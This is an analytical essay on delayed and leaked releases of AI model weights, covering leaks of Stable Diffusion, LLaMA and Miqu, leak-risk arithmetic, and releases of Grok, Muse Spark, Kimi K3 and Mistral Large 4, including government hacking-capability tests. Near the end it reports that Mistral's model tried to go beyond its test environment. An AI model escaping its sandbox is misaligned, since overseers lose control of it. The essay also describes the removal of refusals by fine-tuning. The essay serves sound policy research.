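People who only wanted to generate text benefited from the release immediately. Synced reported that Adam King had the full model running on his public website within an hour.

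### Whether any platform used a detector

None of the teams named a platform that had started using their detector by November 2019. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles during upload, as YouTube does with videos, and have people check the results. Gehrmann and colleagues listed automatic tools for social media moderators as future work. Their site had 30,000 page views in its first month, and news sites and policy researchers contacted them to discuss the ethics of text generation. Anyone could check a suspicious article by pasting it into the Gehrmann team's site or the Grover demo, but platforms would need to screen millions of posts.

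A platform may have tested a detector privately, since platforms don't publish the details of how they fight abuse. OpenAI found that in public statements, platforms including Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft consistently stressed signals outside the text, such as IP addresses, links between accounts and the timing of posts. These methods also work against spam written by hand, and platforms were using them before GPT-2. OpenAI expected that more platforms would need to adopt them, because in the long run no detector that looks only at text could keep up with better generators. The nine months produced a good deal of research, but no known case of a platform strengthening its defenses against generated text.

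The RoBERTa detector remained useful for about a year. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey, describes it as the strongest method available for detecting machine-written tweets, news from several generators and product reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2. It performed poorly on text from later models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), researchers tested OpenAI's 2019 detector and three other public ones on text from 23 versions of language models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts. They concluded that public detectors fail to separate human-written scientific text from text that an AI has rewritten. *DetectZoo* (2026), a paper on a testing toolkit, gives AUC scores between 0.30 and 0.66 for two RoBERTa-based detectors on text from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and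 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower one means that the detector tends to rate human text as more machine-like. Newer methods do far better. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the strongest closed language models now match purpose-built detectors, with false alarm rates close to zero.

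## Weights that leaked before the planned date: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and a Mistral prototype

OpenAI kept GPT-2's weights private until it chose to publish them, but the delay became less effective because other people trained their own versions. A delay can also fail because someone with access to the weights leaks them. Weights leaked for the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, and an older model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Each developer had given the weights to outsiders. Only Stable Diffusion's developers had promised to publish them, so only that leak cut a closed period short.

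### Stable Diffusion lost about five days

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, and the London startup Stability AI provided the computing and ran the release. People first used the model in a hosted beta on the chat service Discord. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that more than 10,000 testers were creating 1.7 million images a day.

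On August 10, 2022, Stability AI announced that researchers could request the Stable Diffusion weights through Hugging Face. The news site ActuIA puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. They could use the weights only for research and could not share them without the developers' consent. When the developers published the model, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced these terms with a public licence dated August 22.

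For those twelve days, about a thousand people outside the project could have a full working copy of the model, and only their promise not to share it kept it private. Ten times as many testers used a hosted version, which didn't require a copy.

The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before the official release. Accounts differ on the day. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to August 17. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew write that the leak came a few days before a release planned for August 22. Solaiman puts it 12 days after the first hosted release. Twelve days after August 10 is August 22, the planned release date, so Solaiman was probably counting from the start of the Discord beta. Stability AI's announcement doesn't give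 a date for the beta, but if the leak happened on August 17, the beta would have begun around August 5.

On those dates, the closed period would have lasted about 17 days, and the leak cut off the last five. It cut off more if Stability AI had meant to wait longer. On August 18, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) still put the public release "in the coming weeks". The company may have hurried the release after the leak, though Casper, Christoffersen and Yew treat August 22 as the originally planned date.

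None of these accounts identifies the leaker. Applicants only had to sign up with an email address and explain why they wanted the model. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a person with a good gaming computer could run the leaked file at home.

During the closed period, Stability AI drew on data from the beta, wrote a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and added a classifier that removes unwanted images, according to its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Esser's update also added an invisible watermark that lets software recognise the pictures as machine-made. The published weights, version 1.4, had slightly more training than the researchers' version 1.3.

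People with the leaked file could leave out the classifier and the watermark, but so could people who downloaded the official one. Solaiman notes that even when switched on, the classifier mostly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through. The leak therefore bypassed little protection that would have lasted beyond August 22.

Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes a TechCrunch report of August 24 that 4chan users were making nude pictures of celebrities with Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". The same report noted that few laws specifically covered pornographic deepfakes.

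Casper, Christoffersen and Yew compare this with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator, which had been available to some users since April. OpenAI filtered requests and pictures and banned users who kept trying to break its rules, and the three knew of no clear case of a user getting particularly offensive images from it. Their comparison is good evidence that closed deployment prevents misuse while it lasts, but not that it makes later publication safer. The leak added little harm because the delay was preventing little. Reddit banned several forums for AI pornography only after people had started using them, and the law would not have protected victims any better five days later.

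### Meta had not promised to publish LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a set of language models for researchers. It granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, which Meta said would help prevent misuse. Meta intended to keep choosing who got the weights. It had not promised a later open release and ran no public hosted version, so LLaMA had no closed period like Stable Diffusion's.

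Meta's limits on access to LLaMA lasted about a week before a 4chan user posted the weights as a torrent. People download a torrent's files from each other's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a copy, calling it an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement. GitHub took the repository offline, and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights. These steps made LLaMA harder to find on the main sites but could not remove the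 copies people already had.

They also affected law-abiding users most. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it ironic that bad actors will use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respect Meta's copyright. It concludes that open release does more good than restricted release. This unequal access is a good argument for widening legitimate access after a leak, but a weaker one for publishing in the first place, because before the leak Meta's rule kept out most bad actors as well.

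In July 2023 Meta publicly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about the later Mistral leak, one user claims, without giving evidence, that Llama 2 would not exist if its predecessor had not leaked. A leak could plausibly push a company to publish its weights, since it faces the drawbacks of openness either way and gets the credit only if it publishes.

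### Miqu came from a customer's employee

On about January 28, 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b without saying where it came from. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan. People noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found that on most tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model whose weights Mistral had published. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

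Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X a few days later that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the prototype. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his statement at length. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

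The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its parameters were stored with fewer digits so that the model would run on smaller computers. This didn't protect it much, because another user soon converted the files back into the ordinary format, which makes a model easier to fine-tune. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can show that a copy is the developer's, and perhaps which customer received it, but only after the copy has turned up. Mensch did not say whether he had identified the employee through the watermark.

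Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but Mensch commented under them that the poster "might consider attribution". When a user in the discussion thread *Ethical issue(s)* asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral, another promised to upload it again and a third was already sharing it by torrent, so a takedown would have been no more effective than Meta's had been for LLaMA.

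Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was four months old and the company had better ones. Other developers could take the precaution of giving partners an older or weaker version. This may work well for showing customers a prototype, but it removes much of the benefit for defenders. A security team that practises on last year's model won't find the flaws that attackers will find with this year's. Similarly, outside researchers in 2019 couldn't build the best detector for the full GPT-2 from its smallest version.

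### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

To give defenders a head start, a developer has to let them use the model. If that means sending them the weights, the weights could leak from any recipient, and one leak is enough to make them public. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew similarly argue that the weakest link determines how accessible a technology is.

The arithmetic is simple if every recipient has the same small chance of leaking the weights in any month, independently of the others. Call that chance p, the number of recipients n, and the number of months t. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n × t times, so

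chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose that p is 0.1% a month. This number is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured it. With 50 recipients over six months, n × t is 300. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of a leak. Other numbers of recipients give these results for a closed period planned to last six months:

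| Recipients of the weights | Chance of a leak within six months | Average time the weights stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 5.9 months |
| 10 | 6% | 5.8 months |
| 50 | 26% | 5.2 months |
| 200 | 70% | 3.5 months |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1.0 month |

The last column shows the time until a leak or the planned date, whichever comes first. A developer who increases the number of recipients from 50 to 1,000 brings in twenty times as many defenders but leaves them, on average, about one month instead of five.

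The chance of a leak depends heavily on the assumed leak rate per recipient. With 50 recipients over six months, it is 3% at a rate of 0.01% a month and 95% at 1% a month. The Stable Diffusion leak gives a very rough estimate of the rate. About 1,000 researchers had access to the weights for a week, or some 230 recipient-months, and one leak in that time is a rate of about 0.4% a month. At that rate, the chance of a leak with 50 recipients over six months would be 70%.

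That estimate is probably too high for a careful programme. It comes from a single case, chosen because the model leaked, in which screening was light and hobbyists badly wanted the model. It also assumes that the leaker was one of the researchers. Four organisations held GPT-2's larger models under legal agreements for up to six months in 2019, with no known leak. But even at 0.4% a month per recipient, the chance of a leak among the four would have been only about 9%, so their record is only weak evidence about the true rate.

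The assumption that recipients are independent is also doubtful. If 50 companies store the weights with the same cloud provider, one break-in there could expose all the copies. Attackers can also target the host of a gated download, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in 2026. The leak rate per company should also reflect how many people handle the files. Mistral gave its model to companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. If 50 companies each let 20 people handle the files, a thousand people could leak them.

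Developers can lower the leak rate by choosing recipients carefully, restricting which staff can touch the files, and writing contracts with real penalties. They can also shorten the period before release. At 0.1% a month per recipient, a developer who wants to keep the chance of a leak under 5% can give the weights to only eight recipients for six months, but to about 110 for two weeks. However, larger groups of defenders tend to need more time, because even the slowest members have to test and install their repairs.

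One defender can protect many others. The company that maintains a widely used operating system can write a repair for all its users, while a hospital can usually repair only its own machines. Eight recipients who maintain common software may therefore accomplish more than a thousand who only run it. Customers still have to install the repairs, but they don't need the model to do that.

### Giving access without giving the weights

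Most defenders don't need the weights. A bank looking for flaws in its own software needs the model's answers, which the developer can provide from its own servers. If a partner leaks a password or an API key, the developer can cancel it, which it can't do with leaked weights. Solaiman adds that limiting who may download a model is unreliable, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer can't watch them all.

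To compare API access with sharing the weights, assume that each of 50 partners has the same 0.1% chance a month of losing its API key to an attacker, and that the developer notices and cancels a stolen key after three days. Over six months there would be an average of 0.3 thefts, giving attackers about one day of access. If the partners had the weights instead, the developer would lose an average of about 25 days of the closed period, and an attacker would keep the model afterwards. Keys are probably easier to steal than weights, since they are short strings of text that people paste into programs. But even if partners lost keys ten times as often, attackers would get about nine days of access, and the developer could still filter and record what they did.

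The three-day assumption is optimistic if the attacker is careful. Someone who uses a stolen key for ordinary-looking security work may resemble the partner it belongs to, particularly if the developer has switched off filters so that the partner can study attacks. An API user can also train another model on the model's answers (distillation) without obtaining the weights. None of this protects against a break-in at the developer, which has to guard the original copy however few partners it has.

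Hosted access can subject defenders to refusals like those that hampered Hugging Face's investigation. It also requires them to send their code, network details or other sensitive data to the developer, which some companies and governments won't do.

Some ways of sharing a model, such as Thinking Machines' hosted fine-tuning, lie between an API and a plain file. Solaiman also lists encryption schemes under which only a user with a key can run a model, one of which ties the model to trusted hardware. That would help if a thief copied the encrypted file, but it would not necessarily stop an insider like the Miqu leaker, who had permission to use the model, unless the hardware also prevented people from extracting the decrypted weights. Solaiman notes that a review found many such methods vulnerable to attack, and unsuitable for commercial use because they verify who owns a model and not who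 is using it.

Information about a model can leak even when its weights do not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that an accidental data leak had revealed a model Anthropic was already testing with early-access customers. Anthropic confirmed that the model was more capable than anything the company had released. Such a leak doesn't end a head start as the 4chan torrents did, because nobody can run a model from a description. It can still shorten one, because rivals learn that the capability is within reach and attackers learn that defenders may soon be repairing the flaws they rely on.

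## Weights published months after the closed version: Grok and Muse Spark

Mistral could dismiss the Miqu leak because it had stronger models by then. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta have chosen to publish weights in the same situation. Each first ran a model on its own servers, then released the weights after a newer model had replaced it. These releases come closer than most to opening an API and publishing the weights some months later. But the two companies mostly cited openness and competition as their reasons, and there is no sign that anyone outside them used the months to prepare.

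### Grok

xAI launched Grok in late 2023 as an extra for paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network. On a Monday in March 2024 Musk said that the company would open the model, and by Sunday the weights were public. Futurism puts the interval at roughly four months. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced*, Musk wanted developers and researchers to be able to look into the model and build on it. He was also suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, for abandoning its original ideals, and that complaint is easier to make for someone whose own model is open. Futurism turned the argument against him in February 2025, because xAI had kept every later model closed.

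xAI published a different version of Grok from the chatbot that subscribers had been using. Teslarati quotes xAI's description of the file as a "raw base model checkpoint" from the end of pre-training, the main phase of training, in October 2023. xAI had not fine-tuned it for dialogue or any other task. Because the file was older than the hosted service, nothing xAI learned from subscribers' conversations could have made it safer.

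The second release came in August 2025, when xAI put the weights of Grok 2 on Hugging Face. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as "our best model last year" in a post reproduced in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). By then xAI had launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. In the same post Musk promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months".

| Model | First hosted | Weights published | Interval | State of the model on publication |
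|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | about November 2023 | March 2024 | about 4 months | Unfinished version from October 2023 |
| Grok 2 ("Grok 2.5") | 2024 | August 2025 | at least 7 months | Two generations behind Grok 4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | promised for about February 2026 | 18 months by August 2026, apparently still closed | Behind Grok 4 since July 2025 |

Musk repeated the Grok 3 promise when it came due. TechBriefly (2026) reported in February 2026 that he had answered "Yes" on X when asked whether xAI would open the model. About a year after the original promise, Grok 3 was still available mainly through the company's own services, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a weak source that summarizes a Reddit discussion. In late August 2026, the GitHub page of the company, now called SpaceXAI, listed Grok-1 but not Grok 3 among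 its popular projects. This is also weak evidence, since the company released the Grok 2 weights on Hugging Face rather than GitHub. Musk had probably missed his own date by at least six months.

Releasing Grok 2's weights probably added little risk, because anyone looking for a capable model to misuse could already download better ones. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* names four Chinese model families then leading the open field (Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5), and OpenAI had published gpt-oss earlier the same month. But the conclusion about risk is an inference from general rankings, and xAI doesn't seem to have published worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*, xAI provided the finished model's weights but no training code or information about the data.

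Musk's posts don't explain why he waited until 2025, and outside observers saw commercial reasons for the release. Asianet Newsable interpreted it as an attempt to get more developers to adopt xAI's models and so catch up with OpenAI and Google. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, treated it as an attempt to challenge China's lead in freely available models. The licence fits the commercial explanation, since its terms protect xAI from competitors but would do little to stop a criminal. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use are free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to train other large AI models.

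### Muse Spark

Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama models, until it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. People could use it in Meta's products, and selected partners got a private preview of an API. Fortune (2026) wrote that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

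Six months and a week later, on October 15, it published Muse Spark Open. That interval is misleading because the two models are different versions. The announcement on the website of PyTorch, a software framework used to train many AI models, is titled *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and version 1.2 was at least the third in the series.

| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Launched Muse Spark, closed |
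| July 9 | Launched Muse Spark 1.1, closed |
| August 10 | Published a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| October 12 | Announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, closed |
| October 15 | Published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

Version 1.2 was closed for at most 14 weeks, because it came after 1.1, which Fortune covered on July 9. It was closed for at least nine weeks if people could already use it when Meta promised the weights on August 10, which seems likely. The closed period is therefore better described as two or three months than as six. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks", so they came somewhat later than Meta had suggested.

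The weights came out three days after Meta announced the Wonder models. By then, version 1.2 was probably no longer the latest even in its own series, since *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page on Meta's developer site, presents 1.3 as the current version and doesn't list Muse Spark Open.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). This is a safety reason for keeping Wonder closed, but it doesn't explain why a model becomes safe to publish when it stops being Meta's best.

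Meta's reasons for publishing the weights are arguments for having open models. They would apply equally well on the day of the hosted launch, so they don't explain the delay. In an essay that accompanied the August promise, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open AI, which he expected to make up a large share of global use. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his complaint that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports his argument that advanced AI shouldn't be concentrated in a few companies.

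The licence again restricts competitors more than attackers. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to the model through an API. Unlike xAI, Meta lets people use its model to train smaller ones.

### What Meta changed, and what it tested

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people can modify open models and run them on their own. Meta also said that the model met the release criteria under its scaling framework, the company's internal rules for handling severe risks.

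In April, Meta described three protections for the original Muse Spark: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, and guardrails in the surrounding system. Meta's guardrails don't come with the weights, so companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which now also offer Muse Spark Open, each decide what to monitor or block. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, including those Meta added for the open version. PyTorch supported fine-tuning from the day of release, since customising a model is a main reason to have its weights. Although two high-end Apple desktops can run the 816-billion-parameter model, retraining it takes far more hardware, which will deter hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

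Filtering the training data is the most durable of the three, because it's hard to get a model to produce information it never learned. If Meta filtered the data for version 1.2 as it had for the first version, the filtering probably protects people more than the extra training does. But any such filtering happened before the closed period began, so it didn't depend on the delay.

Meta's published evaluations of the series mostly concern hosted use. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over the model. It concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. A later Meta report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, reaches a similar conclusion. Both conclusions are limited to deployment within Meta AI and do not cover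 published weights.

The later report also compares the models with closed rivals. On VCT, a test of practical knowledge in virology, the original Muse Spark scored 49.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. On HPCT, another biology test, Muse Spark scored 55.7, well behind its two rivals at 63.0 and 64.3. Comparing with closed rivals is sensible for a hosted launch, because a user whom Meta refuses can try OpenAI or Google. But those companies can also refuse, so a weight release should instead be judged by comparing a version of Muse Spark Open with its refusals removed to the best models that people could already download.

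When Meta said in October that the model had passed, it didn't say why. The model might have been weak in the dangerous areas, other open models might have been just as capable, or the extra training might have made it refuse reliably. The first two reasons would still hold after someone fine-tuned the model, but the third wouldn't. Meta also used its own criteria, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Meta's marketing of Muse Spark makes the marginal risk harder to judge. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares the model only with American ones in its title. *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, says Meta also claimed that the model matches leading Chinese models and in some cases beats them. If it only matches them, publishing the weights probably added little risk. Wherever it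 beats them, publication made new capabilities available to everyone, and Meta can't advertise that lead while also arguing that equally capable open models already existed. The claims concern coding and long agentic tasks, which are closer to hacking than to biology.

### What replacement by a newer model provides

Publishing a model only after replacing it has some safety value, because the published model is less powerful than the developer's best. Customers can use the newer model, so a security team with Wonder could look for flaws that an attacker with Muse Spark Open would find only later, or not at all. Misjudging the older model should also do less damage than misjudging the newer one.

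The newer closed model gives defenders less of an advantage than it seems. Attackers can often subscribe to it too, although they then face its filters and monitoring. Defenders benefit only if they use it to find flaws and then get the repairs installed, and it helps them even less in biology.

A model that is behind its developer's best model may still be ahead of every model that people can download. Suppose an old model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and its replacement scores 75. If the best downloadable model scores 65, publishing the old model gives attackers no new ability. If the best downloadable model scores 50, publishing the old one raises the best score available to attackers by ten points. The replacement is equally far ahead in both cases, so its lead doesn't show whether publication helps attackers. Grok 2 looks like the first case. Muse Spark Open may be close to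 the best downloadable models, possibly ahead on some skills and behind on others.

If a company publishes a model's weights when the successor arrives, the length of the closed period depends on how often the company releases new models. Grok 2 stayed closed longer than Grok-1 because of xAI's plans, and hospitals and software vendors had no part in the decision. A company that improves its models faster will replace them sooner, so defenders get less time when capabilities are rising fastest. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 three months after the first version, and 1.2 may have followed only a month later. Had Meta published each version's weights when the next arrived, the closed period would have shrunk by two thirds within the year, while patches would have taken just as long to install. The weights of Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, two other open models of 2026, came out only weeks after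 their APIs.

Defenders also can't rely on companies' announced release dates. Anyone who believed Musk would have prepared for Grok 3's weights by February 2026, and Meta took nine weeks to release weights it had promised in the "next few weeks." A fixed interval, which some 2026 proposals would require, would at least give defenders a date. These delays gave defenders extra time and did them no harm, but a group that has seen one deadline pass without a release has less reason to hurry for the next.

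## Weights published weeks after the API: Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4

xAI and Meta published weights after newer models had replaced them. Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, and Mistral published their best models, and each promised to do so on the day it opened the API. Anyone who wanted to prepare for the weights knew roughly when they would arrive, but had between 11 and 23 days to do it.

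| Model | First hosted (2026) | Weights published | Closed period | Outside testing before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days | British and American government institutes, results published |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6 | October 29 | 23 days | Security experts and state authorities, no results published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days | None known |

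### Moonshot did not explain the 11 days

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a countdown page on Hugging Face, gave July 27 as the release date for the weights and offered an e-mail alert when they came out. It gave no reason for the wait. With about seven hours left, 1,821 people were waiting. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, confirmed that Moonshot released the weights on that date.

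Moonshot AI gave no reason for the delay on the day it released the weights either. Its statement, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), explained how the company had built the model and argued that open weights make AI cheaper to obtain and give users more control over their data. Like Meta's arguments for Muse Spark Open, these apply equally well to releasing the weights on the day of the hosted launch. The statement does not mention safety testing.

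Moonshot most likely needed the time to prepare the release, since it published the weights along with a technical report and two previously unreleased pieces of software that it had used in training. For 11 days it was also the only company that could sell access to a model people were talking about, which may have been another reason for the delay. Both explanations are guesses, but nothing Moonshot published suggests that it intended the delay to give defenders time.

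### What two governments found in a week

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still used the time before the weights came out to test K3's hacking ability. They published the results on July 23, four days before the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

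ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the benchmark measures progress across 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32% through partial progress but never reached the final stage, which the strongest American models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

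The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* led with the gap to the closed models, as the institutes had. The relevant comparison for judging the release of the weights is with GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model for hacking in June, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. K3 did better on both, so its release probably raised the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. The evidence is thin, with 41 tasks in one test and ten attempts in the other, and the institutes called it preliminary.

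They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. It had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a path that its designers had built for the attacker.

But the results may also understate what K3 can do in an attacker's hands. The institutes capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI has found that raising such caps changes the ability it measures. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model for hacking and then run it for as many tokens as they can pay for. The institutes also ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3.

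The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. Doing the same for K3 would have made little difference, because its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. Publishing K3's weights therefore gave attackers few abilities they could not already get through the API, but it ended Moonshot's power to watch for abuse and close accounts.

The test covered only hacking, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for biology before July 27. Still, it shows what outsiders can do with a hosted model in a few days. Testing the weights after release would have been easier, but too late to affect the decision to release them.

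The institutes' findings don't seem to have affected Kimi K3's release schedule in July. The institutes had reported that K3 was better at hacking than the best open model they had tested, and that its safeguards didn't get in the way. A cautious developer could have taken that as a reason to wait, but Moonshot had announced no condition for the release, and the countdown continued.

Defenders had four days to act on the assessment. On July 20, Clark (2026) had quoted in *Import AI 465* an earlier UK AISI warning that defenders had "a short window to prepare". The warning was about the institute's estimate that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and 11 days adds little to that.

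Some observers suspected that K3 gained part of its ability through distillation from stronger models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) argues that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics, compared with its strong results on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of this. The evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot credits its progress to a more efficient design.

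### Who can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. This saves computing time but not much memory, because the next token may use different parameters and the machine has to keep them all available.

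The parameters of K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Spread over eight processors, the compressed parameters alone need 175 gigabytes on each. By comparison, Stable Diffusion ran in less than 10 gigabytes in 2022.

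A hobbyist cannot run K3 on a gaming computer, but a criminal group or a government can rent machines in a data centre to run it. Companies that rent out bare machines don't normally read what their customers type into a model, so renting doesn't bring back the monitoring that ended with the closed period.

### Mistral's plan for October

Mistral opened its API for Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, on October 6 and wrote in its changelog that open weights were "coming soon". Unlike Moonshot, Mistral said what it would do before releasing them. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, security experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer safety restrictions, and the public release would come on October 27.

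Giving testers a less restricted version was sensible because that version is closer to what an attacker would have after retraining the published weights. The same is true of the fine-tuned versions that OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested.

Mistral was also still training the model. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the reinforcement learning run behind the preview was "still in flight". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The closed period also served as a sales launch, since customers could use the preview at half price for two weeks.

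Mistral published the weights on October 29. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the published model was an upgrade on the preview, and that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve its performance. Better performance at security work does not necessarily make a model safer, and can make it less safe.

According to News.at, Mistral admitted that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. In Mistral's own tests, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which the company called the highest rate measured among open models. Selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant.

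Mistral also said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand what they can do in its field. That is general research, and ENISA does not seem to have approved Large 4 or published a verdict on it.

### Whether the testers could have stopped the release

Neither Mistral nor the authorities appear to have published what the October testers found. The only public results are that the model improved and that it refuses most malicious requests. Mistral measured the refusal rate itself, with the model's refusals in place. The testers' results from testing the model with fewer restrictions would have been far more useful for judging the weights.

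ITPro's wording suggests that passing the tests was a condition of release, and the weights came out two days after the date Cybernews had reported, so the date was somewhat flexible. But Mistral named no result that would lead it to cancel, and it had strong reasons not to. It had advertised Large 4 as an open-weight model from the first day, about a month after raising three billion euros from investors. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told reporters that he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist".

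Stock told Reuters at the October launch that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and been able to prevent it, according to Cybernews. That may well be true, but once the weights are published, every user has to prevent it themselves, and many will be less careful than Mistral.

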